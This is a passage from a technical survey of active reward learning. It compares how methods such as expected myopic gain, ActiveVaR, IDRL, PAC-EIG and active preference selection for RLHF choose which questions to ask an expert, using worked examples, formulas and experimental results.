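The most direct score is the expected rise in value once the learner has the answer. In 2010, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, defined the gain from receiving answer $o$ to question $q$ as

$$\mathrm{Gain}(q,o) = \mathbb{E}_{R\mid D,o}\big[V_R^{\pi_o}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{R\mid D,o}\big[V_R^{\pi}\big]$$

Here π is the best policy under the learner's current beliefs and $\pi_o$ is the best policy after the answer. The expected myopic gain (EMG) averages this over the possible answers:

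$$\mathrm{EMG}(q) = \sum_o P(o \mid q, D)\,\mathrm{Gain}(q,o)$$

Both terms of the gain use the updated beliefs. If the learner compared its new expected value with its old one, an answer that lowered that value would count as a negative gain, even though the learner now knows more and can act on it. Under Cohn and colleagues' definition, the gain is never negative. The two definitions can differ for individual answers, but their averages over all answers are the same. EMG also equals the expected fall in regret, since asking a question doesn't change what the best policy is expected to earn. In the two-state example, EMG is therefore 1 for the minor state and 5 + 5γ, or 9.5, for the major one.

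Cohn and colleagues first applied EMG to questions about rewards and transition probabilities. A year later, Cohn, Durfee and Singh extended it in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* to questions about which action the expert would take. For each action the expert might name, the learner updates its posterior, computes the new mean reward and finds the best policy for it. It then subtracts the old policy's value from the new policy's value, with both calculated under the new mean reward.

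Choosing questions this way means solving a planning problem for every possible answer to every question. On a grid with 100 states and five actions, the learner has to solve 500 of them before it can ask anything. In Cohn and colleagues' implementation, scoring a question took about 200 times as long as scoring it with Lopes's policy entropy. Cohn and colleagues saved some computation by using a finite list of rewards, 2,500 in one task and 1,000 in another, so that an update only changed the weights on the list. A learner with MCMC samples could reweight them too, though few samples would keep much weight after a surprising answer.

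Bajgar and colleagues rejected minimising expected regret directly because it requires repeated Bayesian updates and planning. The objection is strongest when the learner asks for whole trajectories, because there are far too many possible answers to list. For questions about single actions, Cohn and colleagues proposed using policy entropy to shortlist states and expected myopic gain (EMG) to choose among them. The shortlist may leave out a state where the learner is 95% sure of the right action but a mistake would be disastrous.

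EMG is the best possible score if the learner can ask exactly one question and must then commit to a policy. When the expert is unreliable, however, EMG can miss the value of asking several questions. Suppose action 1 is better by 1 with probability 0.9 and worse by 1 with probability 0.1, and the expert is a Boltzmann expert with β = 1. If the expert picks action 2, the probability that action 2 is better rises only to 0.23, so action 1 still has the higher expected reward. No single answer can change the policy, so EMG is zero. Three picks of action 2 in a row would raise the probability to 0.69 and change the policy. Planning to ask three times therefore raises the expected reward by 0.022, but a learner that evaluates one question at a time will never ask the first. Cohn and colleagues used a much more reliable expert, with β = 40 in their driving task, so a single answer was much stronger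 evidence.

### Asking where the policy could lose most

Brown and colleagues avoid imagining answers altogether. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, computes the α-VaR of the apprentice's regret separately for each starting state and asks about the state where it is highest:

$$s^* = \arg\max_s\; \nu_\alpha\big(V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)\big)$$

The learner repeats four steps:

1. Draw reward samples from the posterior.
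2. Take the most probable reward and use its optimal policy as the apprentice policy π.
3. Compute the regret from every state under every sample, and find each state's α-VaR.
4. Ask the expert for an action in the state with the highest α-VaR, and add it to the data.

The method stops when the highest α-VaR falls below a chosen threshold. MCMC has already produced the optimal Q-values for each sample, so the only extra work is evaluating one fixed policy. The method can also use the same score to choose where to start a trajectory for the user to critique. On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, one iteration of this version took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 866 seconds for Cui and Niekum's information-gain method.

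A small grid shows how regret differs from policy uncertainty. After one demonstration, Lopes's method asked about two states next to blue cells. ActiveVaR asked about the first of these and then about a state next to a yellow cell. Every route from the states on the right crosses blue, so the learner cannot avoid blue from there even if it is bad, and it loses nothing there by remaining unsure whether it is.

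The two-state example shows a weakness of ActiveVaR. Suppose the apprentice has settled on one action in each state. Starting from the minor state, it loses 4 if it is wrong there and 20γ if it is wrong in the major state. With γ = 0.9, the possible losses are 0, 4, 18 and 22, all equally likely, so the 0.95-VaR is 22. Starting from the major state, the loss is 0 or 20, so the 0.95-VaR is 20. ActiveVaR therefore picks the minor state, where an answer lowers the expected regret by only 1. Bajgar and colleagues give scores of 2 + 10γ for the minor state and 10 for the major state, half as large, because they set the apprentice's value to its average of zero. With either calculation, ActiveVaR picks the minor state whenever γ is above 0.8.

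The regret from a state includes the loss from every mistake the apprentice might make later. A question about one action can remove only the part due to that action. The minor state has a high score mainly because the major state comes after it.

In this example, the damage is slight. Once the learner knows the right action in the minor state, the α-VaR there falls to 18, and the learner asks about the major state next. But at a fork, the learner can get stuck asking the same question forever. Suppose both actions at a fork lead to place A or place B with equal probability. In each place, the apprentice has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, which would mean a loss of 20. The 0.95-VaR is zero in A and in B, because each is safe with probability 0.96. But the chance that both are safe is only 0.92, and a mistake in one of them means an expected loss of 0.9 × ½ × 20 = 9 from the fork.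 The 0.95-VaR at the fork is therefore 9, so the learner asks about the fork. Both actions there have the same consequences, so the answer reveals nothing and the learner asks the same question again.

Bajgar and colleagues suggest replacing the regret in ActiveVaR with immediate regret, the value the apprentice loses through its action in one state if it behaves optimally afterwards. This corrects the two-state example, where the scores become 4 and 20, but not the fork, where all three scores become zero and the learner has no reason to prefer any question. Asking for whole trajectories helps in both cases. A demonstration that starts in the minor state also shows the right action in the major state, so ActiveVaR's choice becomes the best one. A demonstration that starts at the fork continues to A or B and shows what to do there. Despite their counterexample, Bajgar and colleagues call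 ActiveVaR a strong option, based on their experiments.

### Information about the difference between two policies

A learner that must choose between policies doesn't need the exact return of each, only the difference. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, build their method, IDRL, on this. Their expert rates states or clips of behaviour, or says which of two is better, instead of demonstrating the task. The learner first collects candidate policies by Thompson sampling, which means drawing reward samples and finding the best policy for each. It then picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain:

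$$(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}\; H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi') \mid D\big)$$

Here $G(\pi)$ is the return of policy π. Finally, it asks the question whose answer $y_q$ should reveal most about that difference:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q\; I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\, y_q \mid D\big)$$

In Lindner and colleagues' example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes are unknown. It can take only four steps, which leaves two sensible routes. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. Suppose the four rewards are independent with a variance of 1, and the person's ratings are exact. The difference in reward between the routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which has a variance of 2. A rating of the apple halves this variance, which gives 0.5 bits of information about the difference if the rewards are normally distributed. A rating of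 the cherry gives none. Asking about the apple and the corn is enough to choose the better route, while learning all four rewards would take four questions.

Lindner and colleagues considered asking for information about which policy is best, but argued against it because the learner would have to keep a distribution over all policies and might use questions to distinguish policies with almost the same return.

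Using the difference in return doesn't by itself solve the second problem, because entropy doesn't always reflect the size of a difference. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the two most different policies disagree in both states. Their difference in return is ±2 from the minor state plus ±19 from the major state. An answer in either state determines one sign and so provides exactly one bit of information, which means the exact calculation rates the two questions equally.

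Lindner and colleagues recommend a version that treats the difference as normally distributed, so the best question is the one that leaves the least variance. The variance starts at 4 + 361 = 365. It falls to 361 after an answer about the minor state and to 4 after one about the major state, so the learner asks about the major state. The learner can compute these variances directly if it models the rewards with a Gaussian process, in which the rewards of any set of states have a joint normal distribution.

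The set of candidates also has to stay up to date. Two newly sampled policies are each best under some plausible reward, so the learner doesn't yet know which is better. If it keeps old candidates, it may waste questions measuring how much better one policy is than another when it already knows which to choose. But each new candidate requires solving another reinforcement learning problem. In a simulated task with a swimming robot, IDRL took about 40 hours when it updated the candidates after every question and about 20 when it computed them only once. Simpler methods took two or three hours.

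### Sorting mistakes into zero, small and large

PAC-EIG, the main method in Bajgar and colleagues' paper, combines information gain with a limit on regret. Here, a policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if the posterior probability that its regret is ε or more is at most δ.

Bajgar and colleagues found a flaw in the obvious criterion, information gain about total regret. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while one of two other actions gives 50 and the other −100. The apprentice doesn't know which is which, so it takes the safe action. Its regret is 50 in either case, so a question has zero information gain about regret, even though the apprentice is certainly making a mistake.

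They therefore measure the immediate regret relative to each alternative action:

$$R^*(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}$$

In the example, the regret relative to each risky action is 0 or 50, and the learner doesn't know which, so a question is informative. PAC-EIG puts each of these regrets into one of three categories: zero, positive but below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, or at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. If $E$ is the list of categories for all states and actions, the score of a starting state is the information that the expert's trajectory τ should give about the list:

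$$\alpha(s_0) = I(\tau;\, E \mid s_0, D)$$

While it is learning, the apprentice takes the action most likely to be best in each state. The proof below relies on this rule, but it can lead to bad choices. In the example, the apprentice would take one of the risky actions, with an average payoff of −25, instead of the safe one.

To estimate the score, the learner groups Q-value samples that have the same list $E$ and averages the expert's action probabilities within each group. The remaining steps are the same as for Reward-EIG, except that the learner uses each trajectory's probability under its own group instead of under a single reward. Drawing the samples again takes most of the time, and took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes per question in the experiments.

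The grouping can fail on larger problems. On an 8 × 8 grid with five actions, $E$ has 256 entries, so with a few hundred samples, almost every sample is likely to be alone in its group early in learning. The estimate is then the same as for Reward-EIG. In the journal version, Bajgar and colleagues suggest saving computation by using only the entries for states near the trajectory, which should also make the groups larger.

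The table shows how the four methods score the two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and an expert who never errs.

| Method | Minor state | Major state | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMG | 1 | 9.5 | Major |
| ActiveVaR, α = 0.95 | 22 | 20 | Minor |
| IDRL, normal approximation | 0.008 bits | 3.26 bits | Major |
| PAC-EIG | 1 bit | 1 bit | Either |

Bajgar and colleagues argue that PAC-EIG would choose the major state if ε were large enough, but their three categories leave the two states tied. However large ε is, an answer in the minor state still shows whether the regret there is zero or positive, which is worth one bit. Merging the zero and small categories would break the tie, but their proof relies on keeping them separate. The tie also breaks if the expert sometimes errs. With β = 1, the minor state is worth 0.87 bits and the major state almost exactly 1, because a Boltzmann expert makes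 fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

Plain PAC-EIG also gives a state the same importance whether the apprentice visits it constantly or almost never. Total regret is a weighted sum of immediate regrets:

$$R^{\pi} = \sum_s \nu^{\pi}(s)\,R^*(s), \qquad \nu^{\pi}(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t P(S_t = s)$$

The occupancy-weighted version, νPAC-EIG, multiplies each immediate regret by a weight $\nu^{\pi}(s)$ before sorting it into a category. The weight is the discounted number of visits the apprentice is expected to make to $s$. A state the apprentice cannot reach has a weight of zero, so its weighted regret is always zero.

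In the two-state example, the weights are 0.5 and 0.95, so the weighted regret is 0 or 2 in the minor state and 0 or 19 in the major state. The averages, 1 and 9.5, match the EMG scores, but sorting the regrets into categories discards their size, so the two states still tie. Keeping the same thresholds for weighted regrets also weakens the link to the PAC condition. If every unweighted immediate regret is below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, the total must be below ε, because the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. But 100 states could each have a weighted regret just below 0.1ε, for a total of almost 10ε.

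### A bound on the number of questions

Bajgar and colleagues prove two theorems about plain PAC-EIG. The first says that if no policy yet meets the PAC condition, there is a state where one more expert action has an expected information gain about $E$ of at least

$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\min} = \frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is at most ½. The second says that the expected number of questions needed to meet the condition is at most

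$$\frac{h_{\max}}{\mathrm{EIG}_{\min}}, \qquad h_{\max} \le |S|\,|A|\,(|A|-1)\ln 3$$

where $h_{\max}$ limits the initial entropy of $E$ over all possible apprentice policies.

The proof starts with a policy that has more than a δ chance of losing at least ε. In at least one state, that policy's action must have an immediate regret of at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta/|S|$, because otherwise the immediate regrets could not add up to ε with probability greater than δ.

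In that state, the apprentice's action also has a probability of at least $1/|A|$ of being best, since the apprentice chose the action most likely to be best. If the apprentice is right, the expert picks the apprentice's action at least as often as any other. If the apprentice is badly wrong, the expert is at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ times as likely to pick some other action as the apprentice's. One answer from the expert must therefore give a minimum amount of information about whether the apprentice is right or badly wrong.

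The entropy of $E$ starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so if every question is expected to remove at least a fixed amount of it, the learner must eventually meet the condition.

The bound is loose in the delivery robot example, which has two places and two actions. With β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the minimum gain is 0.000028 nats per question (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and $h_{\max}$ is 4.39 nats, so the bound is about 155,000 questions. If the learner knows that the reward is 1 in one place and 0 in the other, its initial entropy is only 0.69 nats, but the bound is still about 24,500 questions. Such a learner actually needs about six questions on average, because it can stop once one place has three more answers in its favour than the other.

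The bound gets worse quickly as the problem grows. On an 8 × 8 grid with five actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 15 trillion questions. Bajgar and colleagues used 150 questions in their experiments on that grid. They don't claim that the bound is tight, but they point out that it implies a learner using PAC-EIG, unlike the learner at the fork, cannot get stuck on an uninformative question while its policy is still unsafe.

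Bajgar and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. The earlier bound from Melo and Lopes also allows for an expert who makes mistakes, but it requires a finite list of candidates and concerns finding the right one. The newer guarantee allows any prior and bounds the regret directly.

### Large and continuous spaces

The PAC-EIG bound grows with the square of the number of states, so it gives no guarantee in a continuous space. Bajgar and colleagues designed the score with continuous spaces in mind but left them to future work. The older methods have had more practical use. Brown and colleagues used ActiveVaR to teach a robot where to put a vase on a table. The robot generated 50 random table layouts and asked about the one with the highest 0.95-VaR. To avoid working in units of reward, they measured the loss as the distance between the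 robot's chosen spot and the best spot under each reward sample. Distance is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure how serious an error is, since an error of five centimetres matters more at the edge of the table than in the middle.

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated walking robots, with a neural network as the reward model. They treated only the network's last layer as uncertain, with an approximately normal posterior, so the variance formulas still applied. The learner trained three extra candidate policies alongside the main one, which made it about four times slower than methods without them.

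The limit that Villin and colleagues proved in November 2026 on the loss in each environment connects information and loss more closely, although it still assumes finite numbers of states and actions. After enough initial data, it takes the form

$$\text{loss in environment } P \;\le\; g_k(P)\,c_k$$

Here $g_k(P)$ compares the information that a demonstration in $P$ would add with the information the learner has after $k$ rounds, in the direction of the reward where the ratio of the two is largest. The factor $c_k$ is the same for every environment, so the environment with the largest $g_k(P)$ also has the highest bound on the loss, and the learner chooses it next.

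Their bound on the loss falls roughly as $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, so halving it takes about twice as many rounds. Under the PAC-EIG bound, halving a small ε takes about four times as many questions. The faster rate comes from the bonus for randomness in their definition of value. This bonus makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. The initial phase can need a lot of data, because the learner must cycle through all the environments and the information the proof requires from this phase grows with the fourth power of the episode length. In their experiments, a much shorter initial phase was enough.

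## Fourth view: learn the reward only up to a chosen equivalence

Each measure so far fixes which differences between rewards count. Policy uncertainty includes a difference if it changes an action, and regret weights a difference by the value it puts at risk. On the fourth view, the designer chooses which differences matter for the task, and the learner measures its uncertainty only across those. A designer who just wants the delivery robot to reach the dock and stay there can treat all five rewards in the robot's table as equivalent. But doubling the reward matters if the designer wants to predict how often a human operator errs.

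### Putting a similarity into the acquisition function

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer supply a function $f(R, R')$ that is high when two rewards are alike in the way that matters. Users compare pairs of trajectories, and the learner tries to find a reward that is close to the user's true reward, as measured by $f$.

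The learner can't compute this directly because it doesn't know the true reward. But if its posterior is sound, a second reward sample can stand in for the truth. The learner therefore picks the question $Q$ whose answer $q$ should leave two samples from the updated posterior as similar as possible:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{q \mid Q, D}\;\mathbb{E}_{w, w' \mid D, Q, q}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]$$

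Here $w$ and $w'$ are the parameters of the two samples. Computed as it stands, this needs a new posterior for every possible answer to every question. Bayes' rule removes that need. The updated probability of $w$ is its current probability times $P(q \mid Q, w)/P(q \mid Q, D)$. This factor appears once for each sample, and averaging over answers cancels one of the two denominators:

$$\text{score}(Q) = \sum_q \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w' \mid D}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\,P(q \mid Q, w')\,f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\big]}$$

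Every expectation now uses the current posterior, so the learner samples only once per round. It computes $f$ for each pair of the $N$ samples and reuses those values for every candidate question.

The formula corrects the choice of question in the earlier example. The learner knew which action was better in the first decision, but not by how much. In the second, one action was better by 0.5, but the learner didn't know which. Using information gain, the learner asked about the first decision, which was a wasted question. Now let $f$ be 1 if two rewards have the same best actions and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two sampled rewards agree on the best actions with probability 0.5. Asking about the first decision leaves this at 0.5, while asking about the second raises it to 0.53, so the learner asks about the second.

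A designer who cares about value can set $f$ to minus the regret of following one reward's best policy when the other reward is true. This gives the third view, except that the learner scores a randomly drawn reward instead of its apprentice policy. It also requires computing a best policy for every sampled reward. Ellis and colleagues, whose own choices of $f$ avoid planning, criticize an earlier maximum-regret method by Wilde, Kulić and Smith for the same requirement.

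Ordinary information gain is the special case $f = \log p(w \mid D, Q, q)$. This function doesn't contain $w'$, so averaging over $w'$ cancels the remaining denominator. This leaves the expected log probability of a sample after the answer, which is minus the expected entropy of the updated posterior. The current entropy is the same for every question, so maximising this quantity also maximises information gain. This $f$ is a strained example of a similarity because it depends on only one reward and changes with the data, and the paper concedes that it stretches the notation.

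The paper also guarantees that choosing one question at a time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement if answers never lower the expected similarity and have diminishing returns. It doesn't show that any of the similarities it tests meets these conditions.

### Three similarities and three experiments

The log-likelihood similarity takes a set of comparisons and asks how probable each reward makes the answers that the other one favours. The second similarity is minus the EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues designed to ignore potential shaping and scale. All five of the robot's rewards are at distance zero from each other under EPIC. The third, the ρ-projection, converts a reward into the probabilities with which a Boltzmann user would choose each of $N$ fixed trajectories:

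$$\rho_i(R) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(\xi_j)}}$$

The similarity is the negative of the distance between two such lists. Adding a constant to every return leaves the list unchanged, but doubling the returns changes it.

The designer can take the comparisons or trajectories from the place where the reward will be used, even if the questions come from somewhere else. All three experiments were set up this way.

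| Experiment | The user compares | The reward must work on | The learner has to find | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Trajectories with 15 normally distributed features | Trajectories in which 10 of the features are close to −1 or 1 | Feature weights | 50 |
| Feeding a patient | Movements of a Sawyer robot arm | Movements of a Jaco arm | Where to put the spoon | 100 |
| Writing quality | Comments on Reddit's r/askvet | Comments on r/askphilosophy | Weights on 11 features, such as readability and sentiment | 50 |

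The users were simulated, and their answers agreed with their own reward about 95% of the time. Ellis and colleagues report that every version of the method they tried outperformed information gain on every measure in every experiment, by up to 85%. On the synthetic task, each version did best on its own measure. On the Reddit comments, the log-likelihood version eventually beat the ρ-projection version even on the ρ-projection measure. Ellis and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of choosing questions one at a time.

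These results are consistent, but the experiments measured success with the same similarities that the methods maximised, and they did not train a policy on the learned rewards. The information-gain learner also had no access to the target trajectories, and no run drew the questions and the target from the same place, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from ignoring unimportant differences and how much from knowing where the reward would be used.

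The log-likelihood similarity also partly measures how strongly the rewards favor one option over the other. For a single comparison with a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, two identical rewards score −0.63. Doubling both raises the score to −0.25, even though they are still identical.

### Planning for the worst remaining reward

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) also starts from the designer's intended use of the reward, but it uses no probabilities. The learner keeps a feasible set $\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal F}$ of all rewards consistent with the feedback $\mathcal F$. An application $g$ consists of a set of possible outputs and a loss $L_g(r, x)$ for outputting $x$ when the true reward is $r$. If the output is a policy, the loss can be its regret in the environment where it will run. If the output is an estimate of how much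 someone prefers one policy to another, the loss is the estimate's error.

The learner chooses the output with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss is the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the application:

$$\mathcal{U}_g(\mathcal F) = \min_x\,\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_{\mathcal F}} L_g(r, x)$$

This number makes equivalence a matter of degree. Under the criterion of Skalse and colleagues, feedback is good enough for an application only if all the remaining rewards lead to the same output. Suppose only two rewards remain. The first assigns 1, 0 and 0 to three actions, and the second assigns 0.9, 1 and 0. Their best actions differ, so the feedback fails the criterion, yet taking action 1 loses at most 0.1. The best mixture takes action 1 with probability 0.91 and loses at most 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli recommend mixing the first two actions equally in a case like this, but this is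 a mistake, because an equal mixture loses 0.5 if the first reward is true.

Here, the information gain of new feedback is how much it lowers the uninformativeness. Since the learner doesn't know the answer in advance, it asks the question whose least helpful answer gives the largest gain. This protects against unhelpful answers, but if every question has some answer that would change nothing, all questions score zero, even when most answers would help.

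Averaging over a posterior can lead to very different behaviour from minimising the worst-case loss. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of either 1 or −9 and action 2 gives 0. A learner that averages, and assigns 99% probability to the 1, takes action 1 because its expected reward is 0.9. The worst-case learner takes action 1 only 10% of the time, which limits its loss to 0.9 under either reward. It would do the same with stronger or weaker evidence, as long as that evidence didn't rule out the −9. The α-VaR falls between the two approaches, since it guards against unlikely rewards only until their combined probability drops below 1 − α.

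Noisy answers are a serious problem for the worst-case approach. Under the Boltzmann model, every answer has some probability under every reward, so no single answer removes a reward from the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli instead assume that the learner knows the exact choice probabilities or that comparisons contain no errors. If the learner assumes error-free comparisons, one mistaken comparison can permanently exclude the true reward.

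In the experiment, a simulated user, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner must estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left, and the true value is 0.39. After one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories, the feasible values run from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm outputs the midpoint, 0.2, with an uninformativeness of 0.82, which is the largest error the midpoint could have. Using an arbitrary feasible reward could have doubled that error to 1.64. The feasible values include both negative and positive numbers, so the feedback still doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers. The feedback was fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test the rule for choosing questions.

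### The offset that every prompt can hide

Language-model training has its own equivalence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$. A reward model $r(x, y)$ learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses with high reward, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual model of the choices is Bradley–Terry, which has the same form as the model Bayesian REX uses for trajectories. It gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ as $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$.

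Now add any function of the prompt, $c(x)$, to the reward. The predicted choices and the best policy both stay the same:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\lambda}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}}$$

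*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so it never has to choose this offset. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) uses a broader equivalence class, which contains all rewards with the same optimal policy.

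Each prompt has its own offset, which is an unidentified direction. This matters when a learner trains several reward models and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Suppose every model scores one response 1 higher than another, but the models' offsets for the prompt have a standard deviation of 1. Each response's score then also has a standard deviation of 1. If the learner raises the better response's score by one standard deviation and lowers the other's by the same amount, the difference is 3. Doing the reverse gives −1. The learner's range for the probability that a person prefers the better response is therefore 0.27 to 0.95, although the probability is 0.73 under every model.

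*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) builds its bounds this way, from the standard deviation of each response's score. The method labels one pair for every prompt, so offsets can't lead it to choose the wrong prompts. But a large offset could still hide which responses to a prompt the models really disagree about.

The remedy is to measure disagreement about the difference between two responses' scores, or to subtract each model's average score for the prompt first. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier RLHF work normalised rewards this way, though to reduce their variance. In the original RLHF method, people were asked to judge the comparisons on which the reward models disagreed most. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) considers this a crude approximation to the best choice of comparisons. The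 offset doesn't affect the method, however, because it measures disagreement about comparisons.

### Which comparisons to send for labelling

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, aim to reduce the suboptimality gap, which is the regret on the worst prompt:

$$\max_x \max_y\,\big[r(x,y) - r(x,\pi(x))\big]$$

They prove that choosing prompts at random can leave this gap large. In their example, all but one of $N$ prompts depend on a single feature of the responses, and the remaining prompt also depends on a second feature. With 1,000 prompts and 10 random questions, there is at least a 98% probability that the learner never sees the remaining prompt, puts all the weight on the first feature and chooses the wrong response to that prompt. The loss on that prompt is 6.9, but the average loss over all prompts is only 0.007, so the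 result depends heavily on judging a policy by its worst prompt.

Their algorithm, APO, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $\phi(x,y)\cdot\theta$. In each round it does the following:

1. Estimate θ from the answers so far.
2. For every prompt and pair of responses, take the difference in features, $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$.
3. Compute the uncertainty $\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}$, where the matrix $H$ adds up the information from earlier questions.
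4. Ask about the prompt and pair with the highest uncertainty.

The offset cancels in step 2. The suboptimality gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The gap appears only in this guarantee, not in the score. APO reduces uncertainty about all reward differences, including those that no longer affect the choice of response. In this sense, it belongs to the first view with the offsets removed.

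In tests with the small language model GPT-2 on film reviews, Das and colleagues trained a more accurate reward model on 5% of the comparisons, chosen by their method, than on 40% chosen at random. A policy trained with 10% chosen by their method won 60% of the time against one trained with 40% chosen at random. The win rate was also 60% with the larger Gemma-2B on dialogue data, but they had built that training set so that more than half of its 8,000 pairs were near-ties, which they expected to hurt random selection.

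*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that only the sign of each reward difference matters for predicting which response people prefer. Suppose the learner estimates one difference as 5 ± 1.5 and another as 0.2 ± 0.5. APO queries the first because it is more uncertain, while Zhao and Jun query the second because its interval includes zero. They also criticize the suboptimality gap, since a reward model can identify the best of three responses without determining which of the other two is better. On real preference data and synthetic data, their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones.

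Like policy uncertainty, their equivalence ignores how much a mistake matters. The number of answers needed to determine the sign of a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. If answers to other questions don't help, a pair that differs by 0.01 needs about 10,000 times as many answers as a pair that differs by 1, even though ranking the closer pair wrongly hardly matters.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) looks for the reward differences that could improve the current policy. Li and Yan show that some existing methods favour responses whose advantage over a reference response is uncertain, but then compare those responses with each other. In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have 0. The learner has at least a 16% chance of repeatedly comparing the two zero-reward responses and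 staying at least 0.5 below the best achievable score. If the largest possible reward is ten times the penalty strength, this lasts for about 11,000 rounds.

Li and Yan compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard of comparison improves as the learner does. Comparing new responses with a fixed reference doesn't solve the problem, because if the reference is poor, the results are too predictable to be useful. For small penalties, their bound on total regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. The proof covers a finite list of responses to a single prompt.

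The most useful comparisons for training a policy may differ from those that reveal most about the reward. Melikidze and colleagues tested nine ways of choosing pairs of responses, using 30 language models to write the responses and another to judge them. Their two new rules, which favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, did better overall than rules from the literature on uncertainty and exploration. This held for both reward models and fine-tuned language models, and the new rules matched earlier results with as little as a sixth of the labels. The judge's answer to such a pair is often easy to predict, so it should carry little information about the reward. The pair probably helps by giving the language model a clear contrast to learn from.

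In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on the models' own responses. The active learner chose the prompts with the most varied responses, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round.

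Active selection did help in one fragile setting, training Gemma-2B to be harmless. Random selection sometimes ruined the model's general abilities, and its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, the score rose by 0.1 and fell by 0.4, respectively. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

Oh and colleagues think that responses from the current policy are informative enough for a random choice to work well. That may also explain the contrast with ActiveUltraFeedback, since 30 different models produce larger gaps in quality than one model does. But we can learn little from Oh and colleagues' result about measuring reward uncertainty by its effect on the policy, because their score for prompts doesn't measure reward uncertainty. A request for a poem gets varied responses even if the learner knows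 exactly what the user likes.

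## Disputed point: which measure reaches a good policy with the fewest questions

Most methods for choosing questions have beaten random questions in some experiment. Fewer experiments compare the methods with each other, and no method is best in all of them. The results depend mainly on how much of the state space matters to the final policy. Methods based on the policy's value are clearly better than methods that seek information about the reward when only a small part matters, but the two work about equally well when all of it does.

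### Two starting states, or all of them

Bajgar and colleagues ran the widest comparison, on three kinds of small grid with 16 random instances of each. The agent could stay still or move in four directions, and with probability 0.1 it took a random action instead. The learner started without demonstrations, knew β, and asked up to 150 questions.

On the grid with the jail cell, where averaged-policy entropy gets stuck, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG both led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 instances. This result doesn't show which method is better, because with only three unknown penalties, almost any demonstration from outside the jail helps both.

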